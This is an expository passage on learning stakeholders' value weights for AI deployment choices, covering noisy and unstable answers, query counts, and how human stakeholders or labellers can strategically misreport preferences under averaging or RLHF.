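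Weights are also harder to learn when values are correlated. If the fastest route is usually also the cheapest, a traveller's choices give little evidence of whether they value time or money. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports this difficulty when learning weights for individual simulated agents in a route-choice scenario based on Shanghai's road network.

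The method has also been extended to sequences of decisions, where it uses far more questions. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) tested it on simulated agents with known weights. Each agent supplied at least 300 comparisons for training, and the method collected more as it ran. In a firefighting scenario with two values and 15 agents, it predicted 96.8% of held-out preferences but usually found four groups, although the agents had five different sets of weights. In a driving scenario with three values and 28 agents, it predicted 90.8% and found four to six groups, although there were 14 sets of weights. Groups learned this way can predict choices well even when they combine people who weigh the values differently.

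### Decisions that each level of knowledge supports

How much a developer has to learn about the population depends on how it intends to choose a deployment.

| The developer knows | It can choose |
|---|---|
| Average weights | The version with the highest average score |
| Average and second moment | The version with the best average after a penalty for unequal scores |
| Several moments | The version with nearly the highest average logarithm of scores |
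| Whole distribution | The version that a majority prefers, or the set of versions that serves people best |
| Groups and their members | A different version for each group |

The chatbot example shows the effect of an inequality penalty. Across the three stakeholders, B has an average score of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.082, while A has an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.062. If the developer subtracts $\alpha$ times the standard deviation from the average, it should choose B when $\alpha$ is below about 1.6 and A when it is above. The survey does not determine $\alpha$, so someone has to choose it. The penalty also increases the number of people needed for an accurate score. In Ge and colleagues' guarantee, halving the error in the penalised score takes about 16 times as many people, because small errors in a variance can become large errors in a standard deviation.

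The average logarithm of people's scores, called Nash welfare, gives more weight to gains for people with low scores. A few moments are usually enough to approximate it. If the highest possible score is four times the lowest, two moments approximate it to within 0.04 and three to within 0.01. These error bounds grow as the lowest score approaches zero, because the logarithm falls without limit there.

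A developer could also offer several versions and let each person use their favourite. Ge and colleagues show that about $2d/\varepsilon$ moments are enough for this when scores are at most 1, though they do not claim that so many are necessary. For three values and an error of 0.1, that is 60 moments. Long before asking each person for 60 comparisons, the developer would do better to find the full weights of a random sample of people and test sets of versions on those weights. The developer could also use the sample to find which version a majority prefers, or which one gives the highest score to the person at the tenth percentile, an aim Ge and colleagues also mention.

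Rules based on the worst-off person's utility or on logarithms of utilities also need an assumption about the zero point of each person's utilities. Neither comparisons nor acceptability queries fix this point, and moving it can change who is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that when choices are the only evidence, the only rules that don't depend on the zero point are weighted sums of people's utilities plus a constant. The weighted-sum model fixes the zero point by giving every stakeholder a score of zero for the worst level on every value. The developer needs to be able to defend that convention before using the results to protect the worst-off.

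## Mistaken, unstable and ill-fitting answers

Binary search recovers the safety team's weights in 16 questions only if every answer is correct. If the team answers the first question about helpfulness incorrectly and the later ones truthfully, the estimated ratio of helpfulness weight to safety weight ends up between 0.492 and 0.5 instead of the true 0.6. With correct answers about privacy, the estimated weights are then 0.53 for safety, 0.26 for helpfulness and 0.21 for privacy, instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

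This error does not change the choice between deployments A and B, but a mistake in an opening comparison does. If the team wrongly picks the full helpfulness gain over the full safety gain, the search can no longer give safety a larger weight than helpfulness. It ends with weights of about 0.37 for safety, 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.25 for privacy, under which B beats A.

The developer can check for such errors by repeating only two questions for each ratio, the ones whose answers set the ends of its final range. The range is correct exactly when both of those answers are correct. In the first example, the upper end of 0.5 comes from the mistaken answer, and the team will probably contradict that answer when asked again.

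### Asking every question seven times

Suppose each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of all the others. The chance of at least one error in 16 answers is then 81%. If the developer asks each question seven times and goes with the majority, a result is wrong only when at least four of the seven answers are, which has probability

$$\sum_{j=4}^{7}\binom{7}{j}\,0.1^{\,j}\,0.9^{\,7-j} \approx 0.0027.$$

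If the developer asks each of the 16 questions seven times and takes the majority answer, the chance that at least one majority is wrong is about 4.3%. If each question is asked five times, the chance is 13%. Asking seven times requires 112 answers, or 71 on average if the developer moves to the next question as soon as four answers agree. In the heart transplant survey, nearly half the participants gave up on a questionnaire that the others finished in about 40 answers.

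Teh and Goldberg apply the same remedy to acceptability queries. If a method needs $L$ queries when answers are exact, and each answer flips independently with probability at most $\nu < 1/2$, they repeat each query $r$ times, where $r$ is the smallest odd number that is at least

$$\frac{2\ln(L/\delta)}{(1-2\nu)^2}.$$

All the majorities are then correct with probability at least $1-\delta$. The formula overestimates how many repetitions are needed. For 16 questions, an error rate of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, it gives 19 repetitions when seven are enough. For the 49 acceptability queries that revealed the safety team's weights and threshold earlier, it gives 23 repetitions, or 1,127 queries in all, while an exact calculation gives nine repetitions, or 441 queries. The denominator matters most when answers are close to guesses. At an error rate of 0.4, the formula gives 345 repetitions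 of each of the 49 queries.

### Why repetition can fail

Repeating a question helps only if people answer it afresh each time. People remember their earlier answers and may repeat them to be consistent. They may also misunderstand a question in the same way each time. If the team has a 1% chance of misreading each question and giving the same wrong answer every time, the chance of failure over 16 questions is at least about 15%, however often the developer repeats them.

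Errors are also unlikely to be equally common on all questions. Under the Boltzmann model from the first section, the team errs most when the options are nearly equal, and a binary search converges on such questions. With $\beta = 10$, the team gets the first helpfulness question wrong 38% of the time, and the majority of seven answers is still wrong 25% of the time. The last question offers a safety gain of 0.6016, which is worth 0.3008 to the team, against a helpfulness gain worth 0.3. The team answers this question correctly 50.2% of the time, and a majority would need about 177,000 repetitions to be right with 95% probability. An error on the last question moves the estimated ratio by less than 0.01, so the developer can stop narrowing the range before the differences become too small for the team to perceive.

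Teh and Goldberg say that their guarantee does not cover errors that are correlated near the acceptance boundary, and that exact recovery is then impossible without further assumptions. But if the method learns each sampled stakeholder's normalised boundary to within $\eta$, the combined distance of the chosen mixture still exceeds the best possible by at most $4\eta$ plus the sampling error. An approximate boundary is also the more realistic aim for a reviewer who wavers whenever a mixture comes close to the limit.

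### A limited number of false answers

The developer can assume a limit on the total number of false answers, wherever they fall, instead of giving every answer a chance of being wrong. If at most three of the safety team's answers are false, asking each of the 16 questions until four answers agree always leads to the right result and takes at most 67 answers in total. This holds whether the three errors are independent or all concern the same question, but the developer has to know that the limit is three.

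Alon, Moran and Moran (2026), in *Sorting from Counterexamples*, do without this knowledge in a different task, which is to find someone's ranking of $n$ items. In each round, the learner proposes a complete ranking, and the person either confirms it or names two items that are in the wrong order. Up to $k$ of these objections may be false, and the learner does not know $k$. The best possible method takes a number of rounds of order

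$$n\log n + nk.$$

The first term is the usual number of rounds needed to sort $n$ items. Each false objection adds on the order of $n$ rounds, which is surprisingly many. One natural method gives every possible ranking the same credit at the start and halves the credit of each ranking that an objection contradicts. The true ranking loses credit only through false objections, so a few of them cannot eliminate it. If the learner could predict the order of each pair separately, choosing the order backed by rankings with more total credit, each false objection would add only a constant number of rounds. But these predictions can form a cycle, with $a$ above $b$, $b$ above $c$ and $c$ above $a$, which is not a ranking. Each false objection adds so many rounds because the learner must propose a ranking every time.

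Fewer rounds are needed if each item has $d$ scores and the person ranks the items by a weighted sum of those scores with hidden weights. Alon and colleagues prove that on the order of $d^2\log n + dk$ rounds are then enough, so with three values and a hundred chatbot versions, a false objection adds far fewer rounds than it would for arbitrary rankings. However, the result covers only the ranking, and a correct ranking, such as A above B, still leaves a wide range of possible weights. The proof also assumes that the person never confirms a wrong ranking, but a series of comparison queries has no final step in which the person confirms the ranking.

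### Answers that change from week to week

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how often people change their answers to the same question. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as the years of life they would gain, their number of dependent children and their past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order so that participants would not recognise them.

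On average, participants departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. These rates are high, since even someone who tossed a coin at each of the six to ten presentations would do so only 34% to 38% of the time. The rate was highest when several features favoured each patient, and answers changed more when the two patients scored similarly under a participant's fitted weights. This is hard to reconcile with equal error rates on all questions and fits the Boltzmann model better.

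Instability of this size also limits how well any set of weights can predict people's answers. In the heart transplant survey, the weights failed to predict about a quarter of the check answers. If those respondents changed their answers as often as the kidney participants did, many of the missed answers would be ones they might have reversed a few days later.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate linear model to each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Each model rests on 60 answers about eight features, so some disagreement is estimation error, but that error would not grow with the gap. For 153 participants, both the repeated answers and the fitted models were less stable than the median. These people kept changing how much weight they gave different features, and in three of four tests, a model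 trained on one of their sessions predicted their later answers worse as time went on. Another 147 were more stable than the median on both measures. They started with simpler models and relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them.

That second pattern has at least two explanations. Participants may have grown tired and started to ignore most of the features, in which case a developer should trust their early answers. Or they may have worked out what they thought while answering, in which case their later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. Their participants were members of the public judging hypothetical patients over a few days. A hospital board with an agreed policy might change its answers less over a fortnight, but more after an incident.

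If a stakeholder's weights change in the middle of an interview, the result can be weights that the stakeholder never held. In the hospital example, a data breach moves the weights for safety, helpfulness and privacy from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). If the breach happens after the search has found the ratio of safety to helpfulness (1/3) but before it starts on the ratio of privacy to helpfulness (now 1), the resulting weights are 0.14 for safety and 0.43 each for helpfulness and privacy, even though the hospital's safety weight was 0.2 throughout.

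### When adaptive questions stop helping

An adaptive method chooses each question based on earlier answers, so it depends more on those answers than a method that asks at random. In 2024, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues tested how much this matters in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They simulated people with known preferences and compared random questions with two adaptive methods. The first chooses pairs that the current estimate rates as nearly equal. The second, a Bayesian method, chooses pairs for which the weights that are still plausible give the most conflicting predictions. Each simulated person answered up to 50 comparisons.

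In one set of simulations, the person switched to entirely new weights partway through. With five features, the Bayesian method overtook random questioning again within 20 comparisons. With ten features, both adaptive methods did no better than random questioning after the switch, and sometimes did worse, because they had tailored their earlier questions to weights that no longer applied.

The Bayesian method's lead also depended on the source of the noise. When Keswani and colleagues added random noise after computing the overall scores, the method kept its lead even at high noise levels. When they instead drew slightly different weights for every question, the lead disappeared at almost every level they tried. A short calculation suggests that asking about options that differ a lot helps only in the first case. There the noise has a fixed size, so a large enough true difference exceeds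 it. If the weights themselves fluctuate, the noise is a weighted sum of the same score differences, so doubling the differences doubles the noise too.

They also simulated people who did not use a weighted sum. Some followed a short series of if-then rules, some gave a feature more importance when another was high, and some used information the learner did not have. The further a person was from the linear model, the less the adaptive methods gained. When people followed if-then rules and there were few features, the adaptive methods did only as well as random questions, or worse.

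Because the researchers chose how preferences would change and by how much, these simulations show what can go wrong but not how often. A developer with three values is closer to the cases with few features, which were favourable. The developer could still guard against these problems by including some random comparisons, which are informative whatever the person's weights are and can also be used to test the final estimate.

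### Several priorities in one person

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, offer a different account of why answers are unstable. In their model, a person has several priorities, each with a weight, and does not always manage to add them up. For every comparison, the person tallies the case for the first option, $s^+$, separately from the case for the second, $s^-$. If both are weak, the person is indifferent. If the total is substantial but the two sides are close, so that

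$$|s^+ - s^-| < \tau\,(s^+ + s^-)$$

for some personal threshold $\tau$, the person is in conflict. The standard models, including Bradley-Terry, are the special case in which nobody is ever indifferent or in conflict and each priority can judge every question on its own.

For the safety team, suppose that $\tau$ is 0.2 and that a total below 0.04 counts as weak.

| Comparison | Case for first option | Case for second option | Difference | State |
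|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| 0.1 more safety, or no change | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | Clear preference |
| 0.05 more helpfulness, or 0.05 more privacy | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.005 | Indifference |

The first two comparisons have the same difference in overall score, so Bradley-Terry predicts the same error rate for both. In Flanigan and Si's model, the team answers the second easily but struggles with the first. If the team has to answer the first, it may pick arbitrarily or use a rule of thumb such as "safety first", and the developer will treat either kind of answer as evidence of the team's weights.

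Interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney decisions provide some evidence of such conflict. Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision, including going back and forth, hedging and discomfort with choosing. They found at least one sign in 18 people, and signs in at least two of the three decisions for eight of them. The second figure is probably stronger evidence, because hedging is common in ordinary speech.

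Their model also covers priorities about a decision rule as a whole, which comparisons of single cases can miss completely. Suppose a rule must assign two equally useful goods, one after the other, to two people, and someone wants each person to get one. Asked who should get the first good, this egalitarian can't answer without knowing who gets the second, because the case for either person is equally strong. Flanigan and Si prove that priorities of this kind don't affect the answers, however many comparisons the learner collects. If someone gives equality a weight of 0.95 and favouring relatives a weight of 0.05, the learner detects only the second priority and builds a rule that gives both goods to the relative. By the person's own weights, that rule scores 0.925 below the best one. The worst possible rule, which gives both goods to the other person, scores 0.975 below it.

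The proof assumes that people treat everything the rule might do elsewhere symmetrically, so someone who expects the rest of the rule to favour one side could give informative answers. Developers can also avoid the problem by asking about whole deployments. The heart transplant survey did this by showing people entire allocation policies with scores for access among disadvantaged patients. Comparing single chatbot replies does not avoid the problem. For example, a regulator that wants refusals to fall equally on all groups of patients cannot express this by choosing the better of two replies to one patient.

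### Letting people say they are undecided

If people are often undecided, a developer can let them say so. Suppose the safety team answers "too close to call" whenever the safety gain offered is within 0.04 of its ratio of 0.6. The third helpfulness question in the original search offers a gain of 0.625. If the team is forced to choose, a correct answer narrows the ratio to between 0.5 and 0.625, but a wrong one permanently rules out the true value. If the team can answer "too close to call", the developer learns that the ratio is between 0.585 and 0.665, a narrower range that includes the true value.

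Separating indifference from conflict helps show how large the weights are. Suppose one person gives helpfulness and privacy weights of 0.05 each and a third value 0.9, while another person gives them 0.4 each and the third value 0.2. Both people value a full helpfulness gain and a full privacy gain equally, so forced choices between the two would split evenly in both cases. But the weights on the two options add up to 0.1 for the first person and 0.8 for the second, so the first will probably be indifferent and the second conflicted.

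In simulations with five features, Flanigan and Si found that reports of indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed, even when the person did not say which kind of indecision they meant. In most of these simulations, the learner was given the thresholds at which the person becomes undecided. With real people, it would have to estimate them, and people can also easily answer "undecided" to avoid a tiring question. Flanigan and Si also propose asking people to state their priorities in words first and interpreting their comparisons in that light. This would bring in concerns about the rule as a whole, which comparisons miss, but somebody would have to translate phrases such as "treat people equally" into formulas, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that there is often more than one reasonable translation.

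### When no weights fit

Sometimes no set of weights, applied to the scores for each response, reproduces all of a person's answers. This happened with two of the 80 evaluators of chatbot responses in the test by Pan and colleagues. The cause can't be identified from this result alone, because one careless answer is enough to rule out every set of weights, and so is a change of mind, a criterion score that does not reflect what the evaluator thought, or a way of deciding that is not a weighted sum.

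It also doesn't show that the other 78 were consistent. Fourteen of them gave no answer that narrowed their weights, so only 66 evaluators could have been found inconsistent, and they gave about two and a half definite answers each. So few answers rarely contradict each other. With three values, the answers to two questions can never conflict if the questions' lines cross inside the triangle of possible weights. Four lines divide the triangle into at most 11 regions, so up to 11 of the 16 possible patterns of answers fit some set of weights, and a person answering at random could pass 69% of the time. If the evaluators had got one answer in ten wrong, about 16 of their 164 definite answers would have been wrong, and most of those would have produced a set of weights that was wrong but not empty.

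Even a reliable evaluator can pass Pan and colleagues' check without trading values off at all. They point out that their additive model leaves out vetoes and strict priorities, but someone who always puts harmlessness first, and looks at truthfulness and then helpfulness only to break ties, would still pass. The scores in their data move in steps of one half, so weights of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 give the same answers as this strict order. Under those weights, a large enough gain in helpfulness could make up for a tiny increase in harm, a trade this evaluator would reject.

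Binary search is an even weaker test of consistency, because it includes only questions whose answers are still open, and so always ends with some set of weights. To learn whether a person is consistent, a developer has to ask about comparisons whose answers the earlier ones already imply. An exception is the search for a stakeholder's limit with acceptability queries, which assumes that utilities and thresholds are multiples of a small number. In the earlier example, the safety team's limit was exactly 62.5% strict traffic. If the team mistakenly rejects that mixture, the search ends between 62.5% and 62.9%, and no fraction with a denominator of 10 or less lies between them. The developer then knows that the team has made an error or that its utilities are not multiples of 0.1.

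When a contradiction appears, the developer can look for the fewest answers whose removal would make the rest consistent, and ask those questions again on another day. If the new answers are consistent with the rest, the person probably made a slip the first time. If some set of weights fits each day's answers but no single set fits both days, the person has probably changed their mind and should say which view to use. If the same contradiction returns, a weighted sum is probably the wrong model for this person. The regulator in the first section, which trades privacy for helpfulness only when safety is high, would contradict itself in the same way every time, and the developer would do better to ask for its reasons and add them to the model as a separate rule. These checks do not detect a stakeholder who misreports consistently.

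## Why and how stakeholders misreport

A safety team that wants the developer to think it cares only about safety can choose safety in every comparison. The 16-question binary search then puts the team's safety weight above 0.98, although the true weight is 0.5. Thirteen of the 16 answers are false, but the developer can't tell from the answers alone, because a team that really cared only about safety would give the same ones.

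### A consistent lie looks like honesty

The same trick works for any weights and any questionnaire. A stakeholder with weights $w$ can answer every query as an honest stakeholder with different weights $w'$ would.

1. Both get the same first query, since the developer does not yet know anything that separates them.
2. Both give the answer that $w'$ implies.
3. With identical answers so far, both also get the same second query, answer it the same way, and so on to the last.
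4. The method returns the same estimate for both, so it learns nothing about $w$.

Asking more questions, repeating them or drawing them at random doesn't expose a stakeholder who lies about their value weights. If honest people make random errors, the liar can make errors at the same rate. A stakeholder can fake a threshold in acceptability queries in the same way. To detect the lie, the developer needs evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as a decision the stakeholder made when something was at stake.

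The bounds on query complexity still hold, but they count the questions needed to learn $w'$, the weights a stakeholder chooses to present. Sixteen comparisons recover the safety team's presented weights to within about 0.002. The methods for handling mistakes don't recover the true weights instead, because they assume that errors are random or few. Persistent or adversarial errors require a different model, according to *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*.

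Game theorists have studied this problem in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. A leader who does not know the follower's payoffs can try to learn them from the responses. According to *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), if the follower always responds as someone with different payoffs would, the leader learns only how to play against those fake payoffs, which may be a poor way to play against the real follower. An example in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) shows that the follower's gain from such deception can be arbitrarily large.

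### Exaggerating under a simple average

If the developer averages the three stakeholders' weights and all three answer honestly, each value gets a weight of one third, and the average favours deployment B. The table shows the result if the safety team reports (1, 0, 0) while the hospital and the regulator stay honest. The last column is the sum of the absolute differences from the team's true weights.

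| Weights | Safety | Helpfulness | Privacy | Difference from the team's true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team's true weights | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average if everyone is honest | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Average if the team reports (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The lie moves the average much closer to what the team wants and changes the choice from B to A. By their true weights, the team gains 0.05 points, the regulator gains 0.07, and the hospital loses 0.22.

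The average would also favour A if the team told a smaller lie and reported (0.62, 0.18, 0.20). This report moves only 0.12 of the team's weight from helpfulness to safety, and no developer would find it suspicious.

The team has a reason to exaggerate because averaging dilutes its report. To make the average equal its own weights, it would have to report (1.0, 0.2, −0.2), which is three times those weights minus the sum of the other two reports. It can't exaggerate quite that much because negative weights aren't allowed.

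### Claiming a stricter limit

In acceptability queries, the team can pretend that its standard is higher than it is. In the example with a strict and a lenient chatbot, the team's true limit is 0.5% harmful replies, so the strict chatbot must handle at least 62.5% of traffic. If the team answers as if its limit were 0.45%, this minimum rises to 68.75%. The team has to lie only about mixtures between these two minimums, by rejecting them even though they meet its true limit.

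Whether the lie helps the team depends on how the developer chooses among mixtures that everyone accepts. The hospital accepts up to 70% strict traffic, so agreement is still possible. A developer that wants as few refusals as possible would deploy 62.5% strict traffic after honest answers and 68.75% after the lie. The lie would then reduce harmful replies from 0.5% to 0.45% and raise refusals from 8.25% to 8.875%. A developer that prefers strict traffic would deploy 70% in either case, so the team would gain nothing by lying.

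If the team claims a limit of 0.3%, the minimum becomes 87.5%, and no mixture satisfies both the team's claimed limit and the hospital's limit. A developer who then changed the menu, as Choo and colleagues recommend, would do so unnecessarily, since both parties would actually accept anything from 62.5% to 70%. The strictest limit the team can claim without preventing agreement is 0.44%, but it can calculate this only if it knows the hospital's limit.

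A stakeholder that cares only whether the deployment meets its standard has no reason to lie to a developer who seeks unanimous acceptance. If the stakeholder answers honestly and the developer finds a mixture, that mixture meets the standard. If the developer finds none, every mixture that the others accept falls below the standard, so a lie could only have led to an unacceptable deployment. A stakeholder is tempted to lie when it also cares how far the deployment exceeds its standard, as a safety team does if it wants as few harmful replies as possible.

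### When everyone exaggerates

The hospital and the regulator can lie too. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Battling Influencers Game*, analyse what happens when several parties try to pull one result towards themselves. Each of $n$ players submits a point $x_i$ from a bounded range, and a fixed rule combines the points into

$$\hat{x} = a_0x_0 + a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n,$$

where $a_i$ is the influence of player $i$ and $x_0$ is a background influence that nobody controls. Each player wants $\hat{x}$ to be as close as possible to a target $t_i$. The points could be value weights, which would make $\hat{x}$ the developer's average, but Wu and colleagues apply the game to ideal points, which are each person's favourite position in a space of possible responses.

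A Nash equilibrium is a set of reports where no player can get a better result by changing only their own report. Wu and colleagues prove that the game always has one, and that if all the targets differ, at most one player reports a point strictly inside the range. Everyone else exaggerates as far as the range allows. A player inside the range could still move their report in any direction, so they will leave it alone only if they already have exactly what they want, with $\hat{x}$ on their target. Only one player can be in this position, because $\hat{x}$ cannot be on two different targets.

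Each of the three stakeholders can report any point in the triangle of possible value weights. If each wants to minimize the squared distance between the average report and its own true weights, the only equilibrium is for the safety team to report (1, 0, 0), the hospital (0, 1, 0) and the regulator (0, 0, 1). The average is then one third for each value, the same as if everyone had reported honestly.

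This is a coincidence, however. If the hospital's true weights were (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), as after the data breach, honest answers would average (0.33, 0.27, 0.40), but the equilibrium reports would not change. The developer learns at most which value each stakeholder puts first. Honesty also hurts a stakeholder when the others exaggerate. With its original weights, an honest hospital would face an average of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which gives the least weight to the value it cares about most.

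Acceptance limits lead to the same contest. The hospital's limit is 70% strict traffic and the regulator's is 87.5%, so the compromise that minimises squared distances is the midpoint, 78.75%. The hospital can move the midpoint towards its true limit by claiming a lower one, and the regulator can do the same by claiming a higher one. The regulator cannot claim more than 100%. If it claims 100%, the hospital can bring the midpoint down to 70%, its true limit, by claiming 40%, as if it wanted mostly lenient traffic.

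Wu and colleagues also simulated the contest, without human participants, in a simple version of training on human feedback. Two players had ideal points of −0.1 and 0.3 on a line and could claim any point from −1 to 1. Each player labelled 10,000 random pairs of responses, usually preferring the one closer to the point that player had claimed, with errors that followed the Bradley-Terry model. The training algorithm then fitted a single ideal point to all the labels.

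| Round | Who changes | Player 1 claims | Player 2 claims | Fitted point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody (both are honest) | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.103 |
| 1 | Player 1 | −0.536 | 0.3 | −0.101 |
| 2 | Player 2 | −0.536 | 1 | 0.209 |
| 3 | Player 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.024 |

In round 1, player 1 used a six-step binary search to find a claim that would bring the fitted point almost exactly to its target. Player 2 then made the claim at one end of the allowed range but still fell short of 0.3. Player 1 responded with the claim at the other end, after which neither could improve. The fitted point ended up closer to player 1's target and further from player 2's than in round 0, so player 2 would have been better off if both had stayed honest.

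The theory predicted the outcome well because the fitted point was always close to the average of the two claims. But the players could see all the data, rerun the training and relabel their pairs, which few real annotators can do. Exaggeration needs less information when a player wants to push the result as far as possible in one direction instead of bringing it to a target. Wu and colleagues prove that the best report then does not depend on anyone else's, so a safety team that wants as much weight on safety as possible does best to report (1, 0, 0).

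### One dishonest labeller

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examine how much harm one person can do when a developer trains a system on comparisons from several people. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that each person labels a fixed set of comparisons. In their counterexamples, there is enough data to recover everyone's reported weights exactly. These weights resemble value weights, but they can be negative and do not have to sum to one, and the only constraint is a limit on the length of the weight vector.

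Two existing methods for training on diverse preferences can reward people for lying. One maximises people's average reward, and the other maximises the reward of the worst-off person. As an example of the first, suppose person 1 cares only about one feature and person 2 only about another. One response scores 0.5 on both features, and a second scores 0.75 on person 1's feature and 0 on person 2's. With honest labels, the first response wins by a total reward of 1 to 0.75. If person 1 labels as if their weights were (1, −1), the totals become 0.5 and 0.75, and the second response wins. Person 1's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and person 2's drops from 0.5 to 0. Requiring weights to be non-negative and sum to one would rule out this lie, because person 1's honest weights of (1, 0) are already as extreme as that rule allows.

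A second construction shows how bad the result can get. For example, suppose ten people each give correctness a weight of 0.1, an eleventh gives formality a weight of 1, and nobody gives bullet points any weight.

| Response | Correctness | Formality | Bullet points | True total reward | Total if the eleventh person lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99990 | 0 | 0 | 0.99990 | 0.99990 |
| Second | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

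The eleventh person labels responses as if they cared only about bullet points, with a weight of 1. The trained system then chooses the second response. The eleventh person gains 0.01 by misreporting, while the other ten lose almost all the value they would have received.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that one strategic labeller can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. Their proof uses an example with one liar and ten other people, and it adds up people's rewards, although their definition of welfare averages them. With averaging, the loss is about 0.09 per person, which is still 99% of the available reward. The example also depends on the liar's claimed preference being as strong as the other ten people's combined. In the Bradley-Terry model, people with stronger preferences choose more consistently, so a labeller can appear to care a great deal just by answering very consistently.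 If each person's weights had to sum to one, the ten people would outvote the liar by ten to one.

Standard training has a different weakness. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that its implicit Borda count can give annotators a reason to misreport. In the first section's example with two slightly worse copies of B, B came first because it won seven ninths of its comparisons and A won two thirds. If the safety team changes two answers, falsely reporting that it prefers both copies to B, B's share falls to five ninths and A comes first.

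No set of value weights fits this lie, because the copies are worse than B on every value. A developer would notice the contradiction if they fitted weights to each stakeholder's answers separately, but not if they pooled anonymous answers.

### Incentives in organ allocation

*Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how real stakeholders behave, which simulations and worst-case proofs do not show. The evidence comes from the US system for allocating donor hearts, and most of it concerns patients' records and treatment rather than stated values.

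Since 2018, heart transplant rules have ranked patients partly by the device that supports their heart. Patients with a temporary balloon pump in the aorta got a high priority, status 2, while patients with a durable implanted pump dropped to status 4. The share of patients on a balloon pump then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. These pumps can cause bleeding and other complications, so a doctor who uses one to move a patient up the list puts that patient at medical risk.

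Anagnostides and colleagues consider this kind of manipulation rampant. A more than threefold increase after a rule change is good evidence that the rule affected treatment, but it does not show the doctors' motives. The paper also presents the opposing view that doctors may be correcting a crude ranking for patients who are sicker than their status suggests.

A newer organ allocation system, already in use for lungs and under development for hearts, ranks patients by a weighted sum of attributes, which gives stakeholders an incentive to misreport their value weights. To set the weights, officials ask anyone who volunteers which of two attributes matters more, all else being equal. Small rural hospitals would benefit from sharing organs over longer distances and urban hospitals would lose, so staff at both have a reason to misreport how much distance matters to them. Patients and their families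 have a reason to overstate the importance of any attribute that would help them get an organ. Hospitals can also try to influence which attributes are included. For example, they may argue for measuring survival after one year or after five, depending on which makes their results look better.

Anagnostides and colleagues argue that these incentives exist but do not show that anyone acted on them. Their closest evidence is a tentative survey that gave a weight of 13.9% to having been a living donor. They argue that this weight should be zero for a fixed group of patients and suspect that considerations other than medical urgency played a part. But they also note that such a weight might encourage donation, and people can sincerely believe that past donors deserve priority. Still, a false survey answer carries no medical risk. If some doctors accept such a risk to get a patient a better place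 on the list, it would be surprising if every respondent answered honestly.

### What holds misreporting back

Stakeholders often do not know what the others will report. This hardly matters if A and B are the only options, because exaggerating can only improve A's chances. But suppose there is also a very strict version, E, which scores 1.0 on safety, 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.1 on privacy. Honest answers still lead to B. If only one of the safety team and the regulator reports (1, 0, 0), the averaged weights lead to A, which both prefer to B. If both report it, the averaged weights lead to E. Both would have been better off with B, which the team scores at 0.62, compared with 0.58 for E, and the regulator scores at 0.54, compared with 0.38 for E.

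Exaggerating a limit can prevent agreement. If the safety team thinks the hospital's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 65% to 75% strict traffic, claiming to accept at most 0.45% harmful replies has a 37.5% chance of ruling out every mixture. In return, the team can hope for 0.05 percentage points fewer harmful replies.

Each stakeholder also has less influence when there are many. With 300 stakeholders, 100 for each of the three sets of weights, a single safety-minded stakeholder who lied would change each average weight by at most 0.002. Changing the choice from B to A would take 29 of them reporting (1, 0, 0). A lone liar therefore has less effect on a survey of the public than on a consultation with three institutions, but an organised campaign could still change the survey's result.

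Honesty norms may also reduce misreporting. Many people dislike lying even when nobody can catch them, and a regulator with a published mandate would find it awkward to claim very different priorities. It is hard to say how much these norms help. The players in Wu and colleagues' simulation and the labellers in Kleine Buening and colleagues' proofs face no penalty for lying, so neither result measures how often people would lie.

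The remaining safeguard is to compare answers with past choices. Suppose the safety team once approved a change that lowered safety by 0.1 and raised helpfulness by 0.3. Its helpfulness weight must then have been at least a third of its safety weight. A report of (1, 0, 0) contradicts this, and so does the subtler (0.62, 0.18, 0.20). But (0.66, 0.225, 0.115) is consistent with the past decision and still changes the choice from B to A, so checking against one decision rules out only the cruder lies. A contradiction also doesn't prove dishonesty, since the team may have changed its mind.

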